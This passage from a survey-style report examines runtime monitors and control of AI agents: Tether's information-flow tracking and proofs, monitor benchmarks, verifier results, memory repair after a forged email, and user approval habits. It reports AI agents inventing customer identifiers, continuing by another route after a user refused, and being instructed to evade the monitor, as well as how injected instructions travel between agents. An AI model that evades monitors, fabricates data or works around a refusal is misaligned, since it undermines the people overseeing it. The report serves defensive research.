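patterns. With three ways to copy and chains of up to four copies, that is already 120. A single broad rule could instead block the upload of any file written after the agent touched the inventory, but this would also block harmless reports.

### What the proofs cover

The researchers used Lean to prove seven properties of their test policy. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the context starts without any. Only reading a file and receiving network data can raise the label $T$, and the policy blocks both when the data is Secret. An allowed action can therefore join $T$ only with labels up to Sensitive, and the join of two such labels is at most Sensitive. If $T$ starts at or below Sensitive, it stays there after any number of allowed actions.

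Another property is that sensitive data can reach only local hosts and approved internal services. The researchers also proved general facts about the policy language, for example that adding a permissive rule can't override another rule's denial.

All these proofs are about sequences of abstract actions, and they apply to the real command only if the sequence accurately describes what it did. If Tether misses a copy because a program used an unusual system call, the new file keeps too low a label. The policy may then allow an upload it should block, even though every proof about the policy is still correct.

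The researchers tested this translation but did not prove it correct. A program generated series of file operations with known labels, carried them out through randomly chosen mechanisms, and compared Tether's verdicts and final labels with the correct ones. The researchers also told an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash to get around the monitor in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds each. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed gaps such as missing support for hard links, which give one file a second name. Another model discarded commands that Tether can't track, so the 0% applies only to the kinds of action Tether was built for.

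Tether also depends on the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool and the sandbox working correctly, and on someone labeling the sensitive files. In the test policy, a file without a label counts as public and trusted, and an action that matches no rule can go ahead. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend denying by default instead, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through unnoticed. That would probably interrupt a coding agent far more often, though, since it touches so many files.

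### How well Tether worked

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). In the harmful runs, the agent pursued an attack alongside its main task. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command. They tested Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

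| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 100% of 199 | 2.3% of 218 |
| | Auto Mode | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 100% of 145 | 5.0% of 1,372 |
| | Auto Mode | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether did much better on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks but raised only a third as many false alarms. Neither version of Auto Mode caught attacks hidden inside scripts, as one would expect of a monitor that judges the command.

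Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from changes to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, often as part of installing software. The researchers think Tether was right to flag these. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search of the whole disk, which opens secret files whether or not the agent needs them. False alarms would matter more in ordinary use than the table suggests, because attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether, with its overall false-alarm rate of 4.7%, would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack it caught.

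The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers included only runs in which Tether could track every action, which excluded those that used background processes or databases. They estimate that another 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs need a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. They also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so the results don't show how well the policy would work on new tasks. Because the runs were recordings, the test can't show whether a blocked agent would find another way to finish its work.

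For the excluded runs, the researchers tried a stricter policy that forbids all background processes and database access. It could intercept many of them, including 71.5% of LinuxArena runs. But they report no false-alarm rate for it, and an agent that maintains a web application can hardly avoid using the database.

*Tether* reports that its tracing tool, strace, slowed the experiments, and suggests replacing it with something faster such as eBPF. The paper gives no figure for the overhead, so it is hard to judge whether the design is practical for an agent that runs hundreds of commands.

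### When data leaves the machine

Tether stores labels in the monitor's records, so they don't travel with a file to another machine. Uploading a file leaves every label unchanged, and a downloaded file gets the server's label. If an agent stores a Sensitive file on a server labelled Internal and later downloads it, the copy is labelled only Internal. Labelling the server Sensitive would fix this, but every harmless file downloaded from it would then be labelled Sensitive too.

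An operating-system monitor also can't track what outside services do with the data they receive. If an agent sends a contract to a translation service, the monitor can record the upload and the reply, but not what the service did with the text or who else received it. The traffic is usually encrypted as well, and Tether's prototype decrypts it only for the simulated services in its tests.

When several agents work together, a monitor may not be able to tell where the contents of a message came from. Suppose a research agent reads a web page containing an injected instruction, then tells a payment agent on another machine to use account C. The payment agent's monitor sees a message from another agent, with nothing to show that the account number came from the web. Provenance is lost much as it is in memory, except that the label disappears between two agents instead of between two sessions.

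In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues argue that records should show which agent introduced a claim, which message carried it, and which agents checked or reused it. Even a complete message log wouldn't prove which agent was responsible for the outcome. For example, it can show that a payment agent received an account number, but not that the payment would have been different without that message. Establishing that requires rerunning the system without the message or estimating its effect, which involves the same difficulties as tracing influence through a single model.

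### What a shared trace format would need

Two systems can pass provenance to each other only if they record it in compatible ways. Existing standards help with parts of this. W3C PROV-DM provides general terms for describing where data came from, and OpenTelemetry links the steps of a task across machines. Wang and colleagues find that it is rare for one format to also cover tool calls and results, memory, messages between agents, and changes to outside systems.

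The twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues proposed for a single system's trace would be a good start for a record that crosses between organisations, but both sides also need to use the same identifier for a given file or message. They also have to agree on what the labels mean, since one company may let all its contractors read "internal" documents while another lets none.

The format should also state how each link in the record came about. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the harness logged, links that a model or person inferred later, and links that the agent itself reported, which they consider the weakest. Without this information, the payment agent's monitor might give the research agent's own account of its sources the same weight as a log entry.

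Finally, the recipient needs assurance that nobody has altered the record. Wang and colleagues found no such guarantee in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed, most of which write to logs the operator could edit. Signing the whole trace would help, but checking the signature might require revealing private documents and tool arguments. They suggest that signing only the trace's structure (its steps, links and order) may be enough to detect deletions and reordering. As with signed memory entries, though, a signature wouldn't show that an inferred link was correct.

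## What happens after a violation is found

If a monitor finds a violation before the agent acts, the monitor can refuse the call and no harm results. But if the agent has already worked for an hour when the monitor finds that an account number came from a forged email, the agent may have saved the number in its notes, copied it into a spreadsheet and sent it to a colleague. Refusing the next payment doesn't remove those copies.

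### Possible responses

| Response | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | Stops the pending action | The agent may try another route |
| Ask a person | Lets someone with more context decide | The person may approve out of habit |
| Return a reason | Lets the agent plan a permitted alternative | The agent may ignore it |
| Quarantine data | Keeps suspect data out of later steps | Copies elsewhere stay active |
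| Undo earlier steps | Restores files, notes or records | Outside effects remain |
| End the run | Prevents further actions | The task may be left half done |

Ending the run can itself do harm. If an agent has cancelled a customer's order and not yet placed the replacement, stopping it leaves the customer without an order. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes designs that borrow transactions from databases, so that the system either completes a multi-step task or reverses the steps already taken.

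Returning a reason, as Sapien does, usually preserves more of the agent's work, but only if the agent can find a permitted way to finish the task.

### Safe success rate

The share of unsafe actions that a monitor blocks doesn't show whether the agent finishes its tasks safely. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measure this with the safe success rate:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i)$$

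Here $R_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $V_i$ is 1 if the run contained at least one violation. A task therefore counts only if the agent completed it without a violation.

Suppose an agent handles 100 refund requests. It completes 10 within the policy, fails 30, and tries to complete the other 60 by issuing refunds that the policy forbids. Whenever the monitor blocks a refund, the agent gives up on that request.

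| Unsafe refunds blocked | Unsafe refunds completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 10 |
| 95% | 3 | 10 |

The strictest monitor prevents 57 bad refunds, which is well worth having, but the safe success rate stays at 10%. It rises only if the agent recovers from a block. If the agent goes on to finish a share $r$ of the 57 blocked tasks safely, the rate becomes

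$$\text{SSR} = 0.10 + 0.57\,r$$

With $r$ at one third, that is 29%.

### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, running each task three times. In the baseline, the model calls tools directly. In their Triad-Safety design, the same model serves as a planner that chooses the next step, an actor that proposes a call, and a verifier that checks the call against the policy. If the verifier rejects the call, the actor receives the reason and tries again. After three rejections in a turn, the system accepts the last proposal anyway.

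In one τ-bench airline task, a customer demands a full refund and claims to have booked ten hours ago. The verifier rejects the refund because the record shows that the booking was made more than 24 hours ago, and the agent explains the policy and transfers the customer to a human. The benchmark counts this as a success, so an agent can refuse a request and still pass the task.

Such recoveries were rare. These are the results without the verifier and with it:

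| Model and tasks | All tasks completed | Completed safely | Completed with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 22.7% → 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 21.2% → 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 28.0% → 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant calls on the shop tasks. Yet the agent completed fewer than 1% of those tasks safely, and the safe success rate stayed below 5% in every row of their results table. The extra planning and checking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead they call the verifier tax.

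Safe success was close to zero without the verifier and fell in none of the four settings, so the table doesn't show that blocking made the agents less safe. The last column is more worrying because a verifier that stopped 94% of violations should have greatly reduced the share of tasks completed with a violation, as in the refund example, but that share hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B.

The likely explanation is that the verifier and the final audit applied different rules. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on the shop tasks involved identifiers the agent had made up. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent finished the task. The audit counts an invented identifier as a violation, but the verifier was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer,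 so it would have approved the John Doe lookup. The paper lists 157 interventions in the 345 shop runs with GPT-OSS-20B and Triad-Safety, while the audit found this kind of violation in 93.7% of runs across all of the model's shop runs, so many of the violations were probably never rejected.

Sah and colleagues emphasise a second reason, that agents can't recover after a block. With Triad-Safety, agents completed between 6.1% and 23.9% of tasks after an intervention, depending on the model and the type of task. But the models were weak at these tasks even without an intervention, and a rejection alone made only a small difference. Across both designs with a verifier, 21.3% of runs with no rejections and no tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs with rejections only and 7.7% of runs with both a rejection and a tool error.

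The rule that accepts a call after three rejections had little effect because it applied in only 28 runs. In a separate test on the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-20B gained only two percentage points when the limit rose from 15 turns to 30, and it gained nothing from higher limits.

Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session, which would have prevented the error in the John Doe case. This check is a simple form of provenance tracking, similar to the payee rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested.

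### How far the result generalises

Agent-C had much better results on τ-bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each completed more than 70% of tasks within the policy. Those models are much stronger than the ones in the other paper, and the two papers audit violations differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of enforcement. It does show that runtime checks don't always lead to the near-zero rates seen there.

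In their review, Dantas and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. They call it the most consequential finding from a single study, but they rate its certainty as very low, which on their scale means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The study covered one narrow domain, and nobody has replicated it.

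Their evidence table lists the claim "Enforcement reduces SSR", which the results of Sah and colleagues don't support. The review also attributes the low rates to agents inventing identifiers once the legitimate path is blocked. But the John Doe run had no verifier, so that agent was not reacting to a block.

Dantas and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why blocking might cause further errors. A conversation that contains a refusal may look unlike anything in the model's training, and a result from imitation learning says that errors on unfamiliar states can grow with the square of a run's length $T$:

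$$O(T^2\varepsilon) \text{ instead of } O(T\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step. No study in their review tests this, and the small gap between runs with rejections and runs without any gives it little support so far.

Only two claims in the review reach moderate certainty, and neither is about runtime enforcement. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the other concerns the syntax of formulas that language models write. One person did the review's original screening, and a later check found 11 relevant papers that it had missed, including *GuardAgent*. Still, the review seems right to advise anyone who deploys an enforcement system to measure safe task completion as well as blocked actions.

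### Tracing what a bad input affected

To repair a run, someone first has to work out which earlier steps depended on the bad input. Suppose an agent is preparing a payment to a supplier, Acme, and a forged email gives account C as Acme's new account. The monitor discovers the forgery at step 9:

```
1 forged email ----+--> 5 note: "Acme's account is C"
                   |         |
                   |         v
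                   |    6 payment sheet --+--> 8 email to finance team
                   |                      |    [SENT: IRREVERSIBLE]
                   |                      |
                   |                      +--> 9 payment to C [blocked]
                   v
2 supplier  -----> 4 note: "Acme is an approved supplier"
  register

3 contract ------> 7 calendar entry with the delivery date
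```

The simplest repair is to delete the email and refuse the payment, but the note and the sheet would still contain account C, so the agent could propose the same payment again later. At the other extreme, wiping the agent's memory and starting again would also destroy the calendar entry and the note about Acme's approval, which are both correct.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, describe a repair between these extremes. Their method starts from a set $F$ of memories that someone has already identified as faulty. It follows the recorded dependencies forward from each one, then removes the items $P$ that have independent support:

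$$A_0 = \bigcup_{m \in F} \text{Reach}(m), \qquad A = A_0 \setminus P$$

Treating the forged email as the faulty item gives these results:

| Item | Depends on the forged email? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Approval note | Yes, but the register supports it too | Keep |
| 5. Account note | Yes | Quarantine |
| 6. Payment sheet | Yes | Restore, then fill in from the register |
| 7. Calendar entry | No | Keep |
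| 8. Email to finance | Yes | Send a correction, since nobody can unsend it |
| 9. Payment | Yes | Refuse, then replan from the corrected sheet |

The method follows recorded dependencies rather than the order of events, so the calendar entry stays even though the agent wrote it after reading the forged email. An auditor can still read quarantined notes, but the agent can't retrieve them.

The test for independent support is lenient because one unaffected source is enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a travel plan with a destination and a budget would be kept if a clean source supported only the destination. In the Acme example, a note that gave both the supplier's approval and account C could be kept because the register supports the approval, even though the account number is false.

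A repair can also fix only the dependencies that somebody recorded or discovered. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a summary may retain a fact after the system has deleted the original, and a learned skill may encode behaviour derived from it. The provenance graph therefore has to exist before anything goes wrong. If the agent kept only a chat log, an investigator would have to guess which notes came from the email.

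### Replaying from a clean state

After quarantining the bad data, the system has to regenerate what it removed. Wang and colleagues' method replays only the affected steps that matter to the final answer and reuses the rest. They tested it on 150 constructed cases with shopping, travel and customer-support tools. The method kept every harmless memory. It produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair, and used 41.8% fewer model calls.

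However, the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the language-model repair. Wang and colleagues see this as a trade-off for recomputing less. Part of the reason may be that the method quarantines a derived note only if it repeats a specific number, identifier, date or status term from the faulty memory, so a reworded version could stay active. On 50 cases adapted from another benchmark, the method recovered 68.0% of answers and the failure recurred in 5.9%. The researchers supplied the faulty memories in all of these tests, so the results don't reflect the difficulty of finding them.

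*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) takes the broader approach. Its system is meant to make an agent forget a piece of data in the middle of a task. It restores a checkpoint from before the data had any influence and regenerates everything after that point. If the data first mattered at step $\tau$ of a run with $T$ steps, this takes

$$T - \tau + 1$$

steps, or 38 for data that entered at step 3 of 40. Replaying the run normally would send every email and make every payment a second time. The system therefore only simulates consequential calls during the replay and uses their identifiers to recognise the ones that have already run.

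*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing turns from the prompt does not undo file writes or outgoing requests, so restoring the conversation alone is not enough. The bad data can also survive on the server that runs the model, because such servers store intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. In 25 of 63 audited cases, stored results from an abandoned branch changed a decision that a safeguard was supposed to protect, even though the branch's text was no longer in the prompt.

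### Effects nobody can take back

No replay can undo the email to the finance team. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) separates internal state, which a system can reconstruct, from external effects, which need compensation. The saga, a standard design for compensation in distributed systems, pairs each step with another that offsets it, such as a hotel booking with a cancellation.

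Compensation is often incomplete. A cancelled booking may still cost a fee, and a corrected email arrives too late if a colleague has already paid account C. That payment wouldn't appear in the agent's trace. Delaying irreversible actions until the checks are complete is more reliable, and Tether does this with a command's file changes. If the agent had held its outgoing emails until the end of the task, the monitor would have had time to catch the forgery. But delaying an action doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to it before continuing.

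Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none of the works it coded reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required. The tests by Wang and colleagues, published two months later, are an early attempt to measure both.

### What an approval should cover

Asking a person makes most sense just before an irreversible step, but the answer is useful only if the prompt gives them enough information to judge the step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving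 it authorises whatever code the script contains.

An approval should therefore cover an effect as well as a command. For the Acme payment, the person approving it should see the account, the amount and the source of the account number, and the approval should lapse if any of them changes. AGATE's grants already work this way for exact arguments. For a script, the approval could apply to one version of the file, or a system that holds effects back could show the user the actual changes before committing them.

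The same reasoning applies when the user refuses a request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit. If the harness records only the rejected command, a different command with the same effect will pass. Recording the refused outcome, such as sending a particular file outside the company, would let a history-dependent rule block later attempts.

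### Approving by habit

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. In an Anthropic test of dangerous commands, reported by the blog Hyrax, people blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) and an automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

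Anthropic used its own test data to justify making the automated reviewer the default, so independent results matter. In *Tether*'s experiments, the same reviewer with its default rules also blocked many harmless runs on one benchmark.

Reviewers also seem to develop a habit of approving over several months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the study had no measure of code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved if the agents improved.

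An experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background suggests that letting users set rules in advance does not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, one relied on an automated reviewer, and one set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

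The group with rules blocked the smallest share of overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the run. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but seeing fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the difference.

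People may judge larger decisions better than small ones. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, but about 3% of individual prompts. Users may reject a plan only because they wanted a different design, but a rejection at least suggests that they read the plan. A person could therefore approve a plan once, including its recipients and spending limits. The monitor could then keep the agent within the plan and ask again only before an irreversible step outside it.
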